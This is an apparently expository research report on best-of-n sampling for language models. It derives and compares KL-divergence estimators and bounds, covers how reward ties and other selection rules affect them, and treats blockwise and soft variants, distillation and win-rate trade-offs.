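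Unit tests also produce coarse rewards. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a program by the number of generated tests it passes, so m tests allow at most m+1 reward levels. Programs that pass every test share the top level, and the probability of sampling one of them limits the KL divergence. Adding tests doesn't change this limit unless a new test separates those programs. There appears to be no published measurement of how often such rewards tie, but the tie rate for any one problem can be calculated from the shares of programs that pass each number of tests.

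Reward models that output a single real number should tie much less often, although direct measurements seem to be missing here too. The closest evidence comes from a training experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which a small language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a reward model scored them. On 32 prompts, all eight responses had the same score, possibly because they were the same text. In a separate set of 100 prompts with 32 responses each, all the responses to one prompt tied under two different reward models, as they would if they were identical. The experiment doesn't show how often only some of the responses to a prompt tie.

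Low numerical precision can create ties between responses that the reward model would otherwise separate. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes this problem in models that score a document's relevance to a query. Half-precision formats such as BF16 and FP16 can represent only a limited set of numbers, so different scores may round to the same value. The paper proposes computing the scores in higher precision and using evaluation metrics that account for ties.

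For a reward model with an unbounded score, rounding should have little effect on the KL divergence. BF16 has 128 values between 4 and 8, spaced 1/32 apart. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution in that range with a standard deviation of 1, rounding lowers the KL divergence of best-of-64 by less than 0.001 nats. Rounding can have a larger effect if the model converts its score to a probability with a sigmoid function. The largest BF16 value below 1 is about 0.996, so every response with a raw score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. If many of a model's responses score that high, they tie for the top reward, and best-of-n chooses among them at random.

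## How can the actual KL divergence be estimated?

For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the usual estimate of the KL divergence is the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and original models, averaged over sampled responses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists this estimator and two lower-variance versions, all based on the same probability ratio.

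The KL divergence depends on the ratio of a response's best-of-n probability to its base-model probability. The base model gives its own probability for any response token by token, but no model gives the best-of-n probability, F^n − F₋^n. Computing the quantile F exactly requires scoring every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Running best-of-n many times and counting how often each text appears doesn't work either, because long texts almost never repeat.

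A practical estimator has to replace the quantile with something observable, such as the base model's probability of the selected response or the rewards of the sampled responses.

### Estimators based on the kept response's probability

Let ε be the base probability of the kept response. Beirami and colleagues begin with a simple upper bound. For a response of a given probability, F^n − F₋^n is largest when the response ranks at the very top, so that F = 1 and F₋ = 1 − ε. The best-of-n probability is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε)^n, which is also the chance that the response appears among the n draws at all. Dividing by ε and taking the logarithm gives the estimator

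loose estimator = log[(1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε].

The estimator's average over best-of-n runs is at least the KL divergence. But when ε is much smaller than 1/n, its value is close to log n, which is (n−1)/n above the standard formula. For long free text, it is therefore a worse estimate than the standard formula, which it was meant to improve on.

Their next bound treats only the top-scoring response exactly and keeps the idealised model for everything below it:

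d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n × [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)^n) × log[(1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε].

The first term is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1 − ε. It is the contribution of the quantiles in that range, assuming each response there has negligible probability. The second term is the exact contribution of a single response that occupies the quantiles from 1 − ε to 1. If ε is the probability of the top-scoring response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence.

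For ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the first term is 0.158 and the second is 1.220, so d_n is 1.379. In a model with ten equally likely responses, the actual value is 1.361 and the standard formula gives 1.403. d_n exceeds the actual value by 0.018 because it treats the other nine responses as idealised.

Someone running best-of-n on a language model doesn't know the probability of the highest-scoring possible response, because it may never have been sampled. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose evaluating d_n at the ε of the response that best-of-n kept, and averaging over runs. The table compares the estimators for equally likely responses, where ε is the same in every run.

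| Number of responses | n | Actual KL divergence | Proposed estimator | Loose estimator | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.361 | 1.379 | 1.874 | 1.403 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.302 | 2.302 | 2.303 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.403 | 1.403 | 2.298 | 1.403 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.868 | 5.883 | 6.449 | 5.909 |

The proposed estimator matches the standard formula when that formula is accurate, and it matches the loose estimator when n is much larger than the number of responses.

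In double precision, 1 − ε rounds to exactly 1 when ε is below about 10^−16, which is common for a response of a few dozen tokens. The second term of d_n then contains the logarithm of zero. Functions such as log1p and expm1 avoid this. The probability ε must be computed from the distribution that produced the draws, at the same temperature.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Beirami and colleagues prove that the proposed estimator lies between 0 and the standard formula for any ε a run produces. Using it instead of the formula therefore never raises the reported KL divergence.

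Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the average of the estimate over runs is an upper bound on the actual KL divergence. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments are consistent with this. The estimate from a single run can fall below the actual value. In the earlier model that gives a stock refusal half the time, with the refusal ranked lowest, best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.200 nats. One run in 256 returns the refusal, and the estimate from that run is 0.672 nats.

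The conjecture follows from the exact gap given earlier. The proof below is this report's own and does not appear in their paper. The standard formula exceeds the KL divergence by the average of D over the responses that best-of-n returns, where D measures how unevenly the factor n·u^(n−1) is spread over a response's interval from a to b.

1. Stretching an interval does not change the shape of u^(n−1) on it, so D depends only on the ratio a/b. The closer the ratio is to 1, the smaller D is.
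2. A response with probability ε whose interval ends at b has the ratio 1 − ε/b. This is at most 1 − ε, the ratio it would have at the top of the scale. Its D is therefore at least the value it would have at the top, D_top.
3. The proposed estimator equals the standard formula minus (1 − (1−ε)^n) × D_top. It subtracts no more than D_top, and so no more than D.
4. Averaged over runs, the estimator subtracts at most the true gap, so its average is at least the KL divergence.

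To prove the claim in step 1 that D shrinks as a/b rises, set b = 1 and let s(u) be the uniform density on the interval divided by the density proportional to u^(n−1). Then D is the average of f = s − 1 − log s under the second density. Moving the lower end a downwards changes D at a rate proportional to the value of f at a, minus D. Since D is an average of f, this rate is never negative if f is largest at a. As a function of s, f has its minimum at s = 1 and grows on both sides, so its maximum is at one of the two ends of the interval. At the upper end, s is the average of 1, a, a², …, a^(n−1). At the lower end, s is that average divided by a^(n−1). An arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean, here a^((n−1)/2), so the two values of s multiply to at least 1, which is enough to make f larger at the lower end.

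The proof also shows that the proposed estimator subtracts less than it could. Subtracting all of D_top still leaves an upper bound on average, and it gives a tighter estimator:

log[(1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε] + (n−1)·(1−ε)^n·log(1−ε)/(1 − (1−ε)^n).

This is the loose estimator plus a negative correction that approaches −(n−1)/n for rare responses. For ten equally likely responses and n = 10, it gives 1.366, while the actual value is 1.361. For a thousand equally likely responses and n = 1,000, it gives 5.868, which matches the actual value to three decimals.

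### How many runs the estimate needs

The estimate varies from run to run when different runs keep responses of very different probability. The earlier five-response model, whose best response has a probability of one in 10,000, is an extreme case. At n = 1,000, a run keeps the best response 9.5% of the time, which gives an estimate of 5.909 nats. Otherwise it keeps a common response, which gives an estimate of 1.386. The average over runs, 1.817, agrees with the actual KL divergence to three decimals, but no single run gives an estimate close to it. Ten runs all miss the best response 37% of the time, and their average is then 1.386.

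Beirami and colleagues show the spread of the estimates with a "tilted minimum" and a "tilted maximum", which are averages that give extra weight to low and high estimates, respectively. In the five-response model at n = 1,000, they are about 1.49 and 3.65.

Their guidance on the number of runs is too optimistic. Since the estimate lies between 0 and the standard formula, its standard deviation is at most log n, and they conclude that averaging on the order of log n × log(1/δ) runs brings the standard deviation below δ. But the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the number needed grows with 1/δ². In the five-response model, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.33 at n = 1,000, so reducing it to 0.1 nats takes about 180 runs and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,000. Their rule would only double the number of runs between those two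 targets. A quantity between 0 and C has a standard deviation of at most C/2, so C²/(4δ²) runs are always enough. With C equal to the standard formula, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that is about 870 runs of 1,000 responses each.

Open-ended prompts need far fewer samples. If every response has a probability far below 1/n, the estimate is close to the standard formula's value in every run.

Beirami and colleagues suggest reusing the draws through the bootstrap, which resamples existing data. The WebGPT weighting scheme described earlier also reuses the draws, but without resampling. Applying its weights to d_n(ε) gives the same average as separate runs on the same responses, and the variance is never larger.

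### Tests on chosen distributions and on Gemma

In published work, the proposed estimator has been tested on cases where the exact KL divergence is known and on a real language model.

In the first group, Beirami and colleagues found that the estimator stayed close to the exact curve for all four of their models with equally likely responses, which had from 10 to 10,000 responses. Because ε never changes in such models, these tests don't show how noise affects the estimator. Beirami and colleagues then built two distributions by hand, the five-response model and one with 200 responses. In the larger one, the best response has a probability of one in 100,000, the second best one in 1,000 and the third best one in 10. The KL divergence rises in stages, with a plateau until n is large enough for the sample to be likely to include the next better response, at about n = 1,000 and again at about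 n = 100,000. The standard formula misses these plateaus, but the average of the estimator follows them. The plotted curves are averages, and a practitioner would need many runs to get close to them.

The second group starts with the four Gemma 2 prompts described earlier, from the Alpaca dataset. On the two prompts with a likely best answer, such as the capital of France, the estimator was far below the standard formula and very close to d_n evaluated at the top response's probability. Beirami and colleagues saw similar trends when the reward was negative length instead of likelihood. They added four prompts asking for German and French translations of "I want to buy bread", which has few good translations, and of their own abstract, which has a great many.

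The agreement on Gemma is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exact KL divergence is unknown there and the comparison is between two values of the same function d_n. When the reward is the response's likelihood, best-of-n soon selects the most likely response it can find as n grows, and the two values of ε are then equal.

The comparison with the top response has a further problem when the reward is negative length. When the reward is likelihood, the best of 100 samples is at most as probable as the true top response. Since d_n falls as the top response's probability ε rises, using the sample's probability can't underestimate d_n. With negative length, the shortest possible answer may be so rare that 100 samples miss it. The best sampled answer can then be more probable than the true top one, so d_n evaluated at its probability is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

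A length reward also produces ties, which violate the assumption, shared by all of these estimators, that rewards are distinct. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the KL bound of Beirami and colleagues relies on the same assumption. Because the researchers picked all eight prompts, the results do not show how large the improvement would be on an ordinary prompt set.

### When different responses tie

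Ties between different responses lower the KL divergence, but the proposed estimator does not account for them because it depends only on ε, the probability of one particular text. For the earlier checker that passes half of a model's highly varied solutions, ε is tiny in every run, so the estimator returns the standard formula's value, which is 1.835 nats at n = 16. The actual KL divergence is 0.693 nats, so the estimate is still an upper bound.

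Replacing ε with the level mass of the kept response fixes this. The proof above then holds with each reward level treated as one response.

Another estimator, from *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), needs no model probabilities. It is an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random but favours higher rewards. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case, which always picks the highest reward. The bound is log n minus the average entropy of the selection probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the choice is spread over the n draws.

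The proof compares two ways of choosing one of the same n draws, either with the selection probabilities or uniformly. The KL divergence between the two procedures, counting both the draws and the index of the chosen draw, is exactly log n minus the average entropy of the selection probabilities. Keeping only the chosen response discards information, so by the data processing inequality the KL divergence between the responses cannot be larger. The uniform choice returns an ordinary base response, so this value is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model.

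Ordinary best-of-n with random tie-breaking selects each of the T draws that share the highest reward with probability 1/T. The entropy is then log T, and the upper bound becomes the average of log(n/T), which a program can compute by counting the draws that share the top reward in each run. If no draws ever tie, T is 1 and the bound is log n, which is looser than the standard formula. With coarse rewards and a large n, the bound can be much tighter than the standard formula. The table uses a checker that passes 10% of a model's differently worded solutions.

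| n | Actual KL divergence | Proposed estimator, with ε of the response | Proposed estimator, with the level mass | Average of log(n/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.416 | 1.835 | 1.450 | 1.813 |
| 64 | 2.291 | 3.175 | 2.292 | 2.379 |

At n = 16, counting ties barely improves on the formula, because a third of the runs contain exactly one passing solution and contribute log 16 each. At n = 64, the average number of passing solutions is 6.4, and the estimate from counting ties is within 0.09 nats of the actual KL divergence.

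Phan and colleagues tested their estimator on soft best-of-n with eight possible outputs, where they could compute the KL divergence exactly. The estimates were close to the exact value whether the reward favoured common or rare outputs. In simulations with 1,000 possible outputs, averaging 16 groups of draws was enough for a reliable upper bound, and averaging 64 gave a result very close to the estimator's true average.

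They also give a lower bound. For each kept response, one draws many fresh groups of n−1 base responses, calculates the chance that the kept response would be selected if added to each group, and averages these chances. Multiplied by n, this average is an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n probability divided by the base probability. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so the result is a lower bound. For ordinary best-of-n, the selection chance is zero whenever a fresh draw scores higher. If that happens in every group, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the bound holds but is useless. Soft selection avoids this by giving every response some chance of selection.

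### Estimating the level masses from base samples

When ties are broken at random, the KL divergence depends only on the level masses, so a researcher can estimate those masses directly. The method below is derived here from the level-mass formula and is not a published estimator.

1. For one prompt, draw N responses from the base policy and score them. The n draws of each best-of-n run are base responses too, so a program that records all the rewards already has such a sample.
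2. Group the responses by reward, and take the share of each group as the estimate of its level mass m.
3. Add up the shares to get F and F₋ for each level, and compute Q = F^n − F₋^n.
4. Sum Q × log(Q/m) over the levels.

Repeated responses need no special treatment because they fall into the same level. The method also doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it works with models whose interface returns only text.

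The estimate is biased when N is not much larger than n. It is the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from a model that produces only the N sampled responses, which may not include the rare top-scoring responses that best-of-n would find. For example, if a model solves a problem 1% of the time and n is 64, the actual KL divergence is 1.498 nats. With N = 64, the sample contains no correct solution 53% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The average estimate over all samples is 1.03 nats. With N = 6,400, the average is within 0.01 nats of the actual value, but a single estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.13 nats.

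Averaging over prompts removes the noise but not the bias. On a benchmark of a thousand such problems with 64 samples each, the average would be about 1.03 nats and would look very precise.

The estimate's accuracy depends more on how many times the top level appears in the sample than on N. If the model solves the problem 10% of the time, even at N = 64 the estimate averages 2.289, against an actual KL divergence of 2.291, because a sample contains about six correct solutions. The bias can also be slightly positive when the top level is common.

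Finely graded rewards produce a different bias. If all N sampled rewards differ, the method treats the model as having N equally likely responses, whatever its actual distribution. For large n, the estimate is then 0.041 nats below the standard formula when N = n and 1.30 nats below it when N is a tenth of n, and it can never exceed log N. These gaps come only from the small sample. If a large sample has no ties or repeats, the standard formula or the proposed estimator is the better choice. Estimating the level masses is worthwhile when rewards take few values.

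## Do the two expressions hold for other selection rules and other divergences?

Many systems draw n responses but do not keep the one with the highest reward. A judge may compare the responses in pairs, a program may keep the most common answer, or the reward may contain random noise. The standard KL formula and n/(n+1) are still upper bounds for these rules, as long as they return one of n independent base-policy draws unchanged. Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh prove the KL bound only for best-of-n, so the extension is derived here.

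### A limit on every selection rule

Take any set of responses with total base probability a, such as all responses under 50 words. A rule can return a response from this set only if at least one of the n draws falls in it. All n draws miss the set with probability (1−a)^n, so

probability that the kept response is in the set ≤ 1 − (1−a)^n.

With n = 4, for example, no rule can raise the probability of a property that 10% of base responses have above 34%.

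The argument doesn't depend on how the rule chooses, so the limit applies even if the rule uses random numbers or another model, depends on all the draws together, or favours the one that comes first. It also applies if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no reward function or quantile describes its choices.

Best-of-n reaches this limit for every set that consists of the top-scoring responses, because if any draw falls in such a set, the highest-scoring draw does too. In the idealised model, such a set exists for every a between 0 and 1.

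### From sets to the KL divergence

The step from this limit to the two expressions uses majorization, which compares how unevenly two policies reweight the base policy. Let w be the factor by which a policy multiplies a response's base probability. Sort the responses by w, from largest to smallest, and add up the probability that the policy gives to the first responses, up to a total base probability of a. One policy majorizes another if this running total is at least as large for every a. For idealised best-of-n the running total is 1 − (1−a)^n, which no rule can exceed, so idealised best-of-n majorizes every other rule.

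If one policy majorizes another, it has at least as large an average of any convex function of w over the base responses. The KL divergence is the average of w·log w, which is convex. The proof for this case is short:

1. Choose a threshold t. For each base response, take the amount by which w exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The average of this excess is the largest value, over all sets, of the policy's probability of the set minus t times its base probability. The best set contains exactly the responses with w above t.
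2. For any selection rule, this average is therefore at most the largest value of 1 − (1−a)^n − t·a. Idealised best-of-n reaches that value.
3. The curve x·log x is a straight line plus a positively weighted sum of excesses over thresholds above 1 and shortfalls below thresholds under 1. Since w averages 1, the average shortfall below t is the average excess plus t − 1, so the limit in step 2 covers both. The straight line has the same average for every policy.
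4. The average of w·log w is therefore at most its value for idealised best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n.

The bound on the win rate follows from the limit on sets alone. For any judge, the kept response falls in the judge's top fraction a of responses with probability at most 1 − (1−a)^n. The win rate is the kept response's average quantile, which is the integral of this probability over a from 0 to 1, so it is at most 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1). If responses can repeat or tie, we can give each draw a uniformly random position within the interval of quantiles it covers, and the average position is then the win rate with ties counted as half.

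*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* uses the simpler bound KL ≤ log n for best-of-n. This bound also holds for every other selection rule, because no rule can make an output more than n times as likely. It is looser than the standard formula by (n−1)/n, but the difference hardly matters in that paper, where n grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### How far below the limit other rules fall

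Suppose a judge compares two responses and picks the better one 75% of the time, however close they are. The factor at quantile u is then 0.5 + u, compared with 2u for a perfect judge. The KL divergence falls from 0.193 to 0.043 nats, and the win rate falls from 0.667 to 0.583.

Majority voting can change the policy even less. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and words every response differently. We draw three responses and keep a random one of those with the majority answer. The probability of A rises only to 0.648, and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, while the standard formula gives 0.432. With many draws, A almost always wins the vote, and the KL divergence approaches log(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats.

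The bounds don't apply if a judge merges several responses into a new one, since the result may be text the base policy almost never writes. They also don't cover a loop in which a model revises its own output, such as the one Kim studied, because each version depends on the previous one.

For the bounds to hold, the number of draws must also have a fixed limit. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a response reaches a reward threshold. If a share p of base responses reaches the threshold, the procedure needs 1/p draws on average and has a KL divergence of log(1/p) and a win rate of 1 − p/2. With p = 0.25, these values are four draws, 1.386 nats and 0.875. The KL divergence and win rate both exceed the bounds for exactly four draws, which are 0.636 nats and 0.8. A rule that may stop early but never exceeds n draws stays within the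 bounds, because it is equivalent to making all n draws and ignoring those after the stopping point.

### Other measures of distance

The KL divergence is an f-divergence, meaning it averages a convex function f of w over the base responses. Mroueh uses the data processing inequality, which holds for all f-divergences, to bound several of them for best-of-n. By the majorization argument, the same bounds hold for any rule that keeps one of n draws.

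| Measure | Bound | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.193 | 0.636 | 3.175 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − log n | 0.307 | 1.614 | 58.841 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 0.333 | 1.286 | 31.252 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n) | 0.250 | 0.472 | 0.921 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.114 | 0.400 | 1.508 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log(n²/(2n−1)) | 0.288 | 0.827 | 3.474 |

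Forward KL is Mroueh's name for the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. It averages the log of base probability divided by best-of-n probability over base responses. We can check the bound by integration. Base responses have uniform quantiles, so in the idealised model

forward KL = −∫₀¹ log(n·u^(n−1)) du = −log n − (n−1)·∫₀¹ log u du.

The last integral is −1, which gives n − 1 − log n.

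This measure grows almost in proportion to n, because best-of-n makes poor responses extremely rare while the base policy still produces them at the usual rate. It remains finite because any selection rule must return a response from a set if all n draws fall in it, so the set's probability cannot fall below a^n, where a is its probability under the base policy.

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. No way of choosing among four draws can change the probability of any set by more than 47.2 percentage points, or the average of any score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.472. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses Pinsker's inequality to bound such a change by the square root of half the KL divergence. With the standard KL formula, this bound is 0.564 at n = 4. At n = 64 it is 1.26, which adds no information because the average of such a score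 cannot change by more than 1, while the total variation bound is 0.921.

The Rényi divergence of order α is log(average of w^α over base responses)/(α−1). In the idealised model, the average of w^α is the integral of n^α·u^(α(n−1)) from 0 to 1, so Mroueh's bound is

(1/(α−1)) × log[n^α/(α(n−1)+1)].

As α approaches 1, the bound approaches the standard KL formula. As α goes to infinity, it approaches log n, the log of the largest factor by which best-of-n can raise a response's probability. A higher order gives more weight to the responses whose probability rises most. At n = 4, the bound is 0.636 as α approaches 1, 0.827 at α = 2, and 1.386 as α goes to infinity.

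### Selecting after every block

In their work on controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise best-of-n, which selects among continuations during generation. The model generates n continuations of B tokens each, and a scoring function rates the text so far together with each continuation. The decoder keeps the best one and repeats until the response ends. According to Mudgal and colleagues, the score of an unfinished text should estimate the reward of the finished response, but the KL bound holds for any scoring function.

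Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ (expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n−1)/n).

The number of blocks is the response's length divided by B, rounded up. The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its blocks. Each block is an ordinary best-of-n selection from the base policy's continuations of the text so far, so on average it adds at most the value given by the standard formula.

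If every response has 256 tokens, with B = 32 and n = 4, there are eight blocks and the KL divergence is at most 8 × 0.636 = 5.09 nats. By the standard formula, ordinary best-of-n needs about 440 complete responses to reach the same value, while the blockwise method generates as many tokens as four complete responses. Beirami and colleagues report that, in practice, blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller than ordinary best-of-n.

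If response lengths vary, the bound depends on the average number of blocks, not the average length. If half the responses have 20 tokens and half have 300, they need 1 and 10 blocks, or 5.5 on average, and the bound is 3.50 nats. Dividing the average length of 160 tokens by the block size of 32 would give only 5 blocks. The lengths must come from the blockwise method's own responses, which may be longer than the base policy's if the scoring function favours long text.

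The bound is loose for short blocks because the sampled continuations are often identical. Suppose B = 1, and at each step one token has probability 0.9 and the highest score. With n = 4, each step adds 0.105 nats to the KL divergence, while the bound adds 0.636. Over 256 tokens, the KL divergence is 27 nats and the bound is 163.

The bound n/(n+1) on the win rate doesn't carry over to blockwise best-of-n, because the finished response need not be one of n independent complete draws. Suppose a response has two blocks, each with an independent score uniform between 0 and 1, and its reward is the sum of the scores. Blockwise best-of-2 keeps the larger of two scores in each block. It beats a fresh base response with probability 11/15, or about 0.733, which is above the bound of 2/3 for n = 2.

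### Soft best-of-n

The entropy bound of Phan and colleagues applies to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws with probability proportional to e^(β·r), where r is the draw's reward. With β = 0 it returns an ordinary base response, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (ICLR 2026) studies the KL divergence of soft best-of-n. The bounds described here come from the paper's 2025 workshop version.

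If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most

log[n/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−β·R_max))].

The chance of picking a particular draw is highest when its reward is R_max and all other rewards are 0, where it equals 1/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−β·R_max)). Multiplying this by n gives the largest factor by which the method can raise a response's probability, and the KL divergence is at most the log of that factor.

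The bound is correctly 0 at β = 0, but it rises to log n for large β. Because soft best-of-n always returns one of its n draws, the standard formula is also an upper bound, and we can use whichever is smaller. The standard formula is smaller once β·R_max exceeds about 1 for n = 4, or about 3.6 for n = 64.

Both bounds can be far above the actual KL divergence. In the two-response model with rewards 0 and 1, n = 2 and β = 1, the actual divergence is 0.027 nats, while the soft bound gives 0.380 and the standard formula gives 0.193. The entropy bound is closer, at 0.055.

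A second result in the paper compares soft best-of-n under a true reward with soft best-of-n under an imperfect learned one. It assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that a weighted average of the squared reward error, ε, is finite. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most

n·β·√ε/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−β·R_max)) × (n·e^(2β·R_max)/(n−1)² + 1).

This bound grows without limit as β increases, so it gives no guarantee for ordinary best-of-n. It is loose even at moderate β. If the learned reward is off by 0.1 on every response, the bound is 0.815 nats with n = 4 and β = R_max = 1. But an error of 0.1 can change the log of any selection probability by at most 0.2, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.2 nats.

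The researchers also tested soft selection on responses from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, with a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. They conclude that ordinary best-of-n works better when the reward is accurate and that an intermediate β can be better when it isn't.

### Non-integer n

The probability F^n − F₋^n also defines a valid policy for any real n ≥ 1, since the terms are non-negative and sum to 1. The averaging proofs of the KL and win-rate bounds work without change. At n = 2.5, the standard formula gives a KL bound of 0.316 nats, and n/(n+1) gives a win-rate bound of 0.714.

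One can't draw 2.5 responses, and Beirami and colleagues remark that it isn't immediately clear how to sample from this extension. Choosing n at random doesn't reproduce it. The selected quantile would need the distribution function u^2.5, but a random n gives a weighted sum of whole powers of u, which behaves differently near zero. Best-of-Poisson uses a random n, so it is a different family of policies. In the idealised model, one could sample from the extension by drawing a response with quantile u, accepting it with probability u^(n−1), and drawing again if it is rejected. This takes n draws on average and requires knowing each response's quantile.

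Non-integer values of n arise in distillation, which trains a model to produce best-of-n responses with a single draw. *BOND* shows that best-of-n is the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is essentially the log of the quantile and the penalty's weight is 1/(n−1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) arrives at a similar objective, n−1 times the average log quantile minus the KL divergence from the base policy. In both, n sets the strength of optimization and can take any value above 1.

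Gui and colleagues train on real samples, so n must be a whole number in their method, and they used n from 2 to 8. Their loss compares the best and worst of n responses. For an exact copy of the best-of-n policy, the log ratio to the base policy is higher for the best response than for the worst by (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, or 18.15 nats at n = 8. The training pushes the model towards this average difference.

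*BOND* can also reach a large n in small steps. Best-of-2 sampling from a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4 sampling from the original one, so ten exact rounds amount to best-of-1,024. By the standard formula, each round moves the policy 0.193 nats from the previous one, but the final policy is 5.93 nats from the original, far more than the ten rounds' total of 1.93. In practice, *BOND* starts a new round after a set number of training steps. If the model doesn't fully match its target by then, the effective n is unknown.

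### Measuring a distilled model

A distilled model generates its own text instead of choosing among base-policy draws, so the limit on selection rules doesn't apply to it. Its KL divergence from the base policy may be above or below the value the standard formula gives for the n used in training.

In the idealised model, the difference is easy to calculate. The log ratio of the trained model to the base policy is its log ratio to best-of-n plus log(n·u^(n−1)). Averaging over the trained model's responses gives

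KL from base = KL from best-of-n + log n + (n−1) × (average log quantile).

Suppose two models trained with n = 8 each have a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from best-of-8. If their average log quantiles are −0.2 and −0.1, their divergences from the base policy are 0.98 and 1.68 nats respectively, while the standard formula gives 1.204. A model's divergence from best-of-n therefore doesn't determine by itself how far the model has moved from the base policy. *BOND* tracks both this divergence and the average log quantile during training.

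Errors in the training signal are one source of the difference. *BOND* estimates each quantile from 16 base responses in its summarization experiments. At n = 8, changing the estimate from 8/16 to 9/16 multiplies the target probability by 1.125^7, or 2.3. Amini and colleagues take the log of a sampled estimate, and that log is too low on average.

Training can also change text in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model copies best-of-8 in 99% of its responses. In the other 1%, it writes 100-token passages that the base policy would hardly ever write, and each token is 2.7 times as likely as it would be under the base policy. The KL divergence rises from 1.20 to about 2.1 nats, but the win rate falls by at most one percentage point.

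Experiments confirm that different distillation methods produce different results. Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, varying n or the KL penalty for each method, and compared how much quality each trained model gained for its distance from the original. Among the trained models with the best trade-offs, half came from their own method and only 4% to 7% from that of Gui and colleagues, although both methods aim at the same best-of-n policy. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than all the trained models.

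A distilled model assigns its own probability to each response, so we can use the usual log-ratio estimator for trained models. Response length is also worth checking. When Gui and colleagues trained only on the likelihood gap between the best and worst responses, the model could widen the gap by making both less likely, and probability tended to move to very long responses.

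## How much win rate does a given KL divergence buy?

The standard formula gives the KL divergence for each n, and the win rate is n/(n+1). Eliminating n gives a curve of win rate against KL divergence, which lets researchers compare best-of-n with methods that don't draw n samples. In the idealised model, where draws never repeat and rewards never tie, best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence.

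### One curve from two expressions

If w = n/(n+1), then n = w/(1−w) and 1/n = 1/w − 1. The standard formula equals log n − 1 + 1/n, so

KL = log(w/(1−w)) + 1/w − 2.

| Win rate | n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.072 |
| 0.667 | 2 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.636 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.308 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.997 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.605 |

When the win rate w is near 1/2, the KL divergence is about 8(w − 1/2)², so a small improvement requires very little divergence. As w approaches 1, the KL divergence is about log(1/(1−w)) − 1, which grows without limit.

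### The cheapest policy for a given win rate

Suppose a policy multiplies the base probability at quantile u by a factor f(u). In the idealised model, its win rate is the integral of u·f(u) from 0 to 1, and its KL divergence is the integral of f·log f. Gui and colleagues looked for the factor that gives the highest win rate at a fixed KL divergence, and found that it grows exponentially with the quantile:

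f_c(u) = c·e^(cu)/(e^c − 1).

The constant c sets how strongly the policy favours good responses. This is also the solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the quantile itself. A short argument shows that no other policy does better:

1. Take any policy with factor f and compute its KL divergence from the exponential policy. The result is KL(f) − c·w(f) + log((e^c − 1)/c), where w(f) is its win rate and KL(f) its divergence from the base policy.
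2. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(f) ≥ c·w(f) − log((e^c − 1)/c), and the two sides are equal only for the exponential policy.
3. Any other policy with the same win rate therefore has a larger KL divergence. The excess is exactly its own divergence from the exponential policy.

The exponential policy has a win rate of 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c. Setting this to 0.8 gives c = 4.801, and the KL divergence is 4.801 × 0.8 − log(25.13) = 3.841 − 3.224 = 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 has the same win rate with a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, which is 0.019 nats higher.

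The exponential policy also sets the upper limit on win rate at a given KL divergence for real models, which are discrete. Each response with positive probability covers an interval of quantiles, and a policy applies one factor to the whole interval. If ties count as half a win, the response's chance of winning is the interval's midpoint. Every policy on a discrete model therefore corresponds to a policy on the continuous scale with the same KL divergence and win rate.

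### Resampling until a threshold is met

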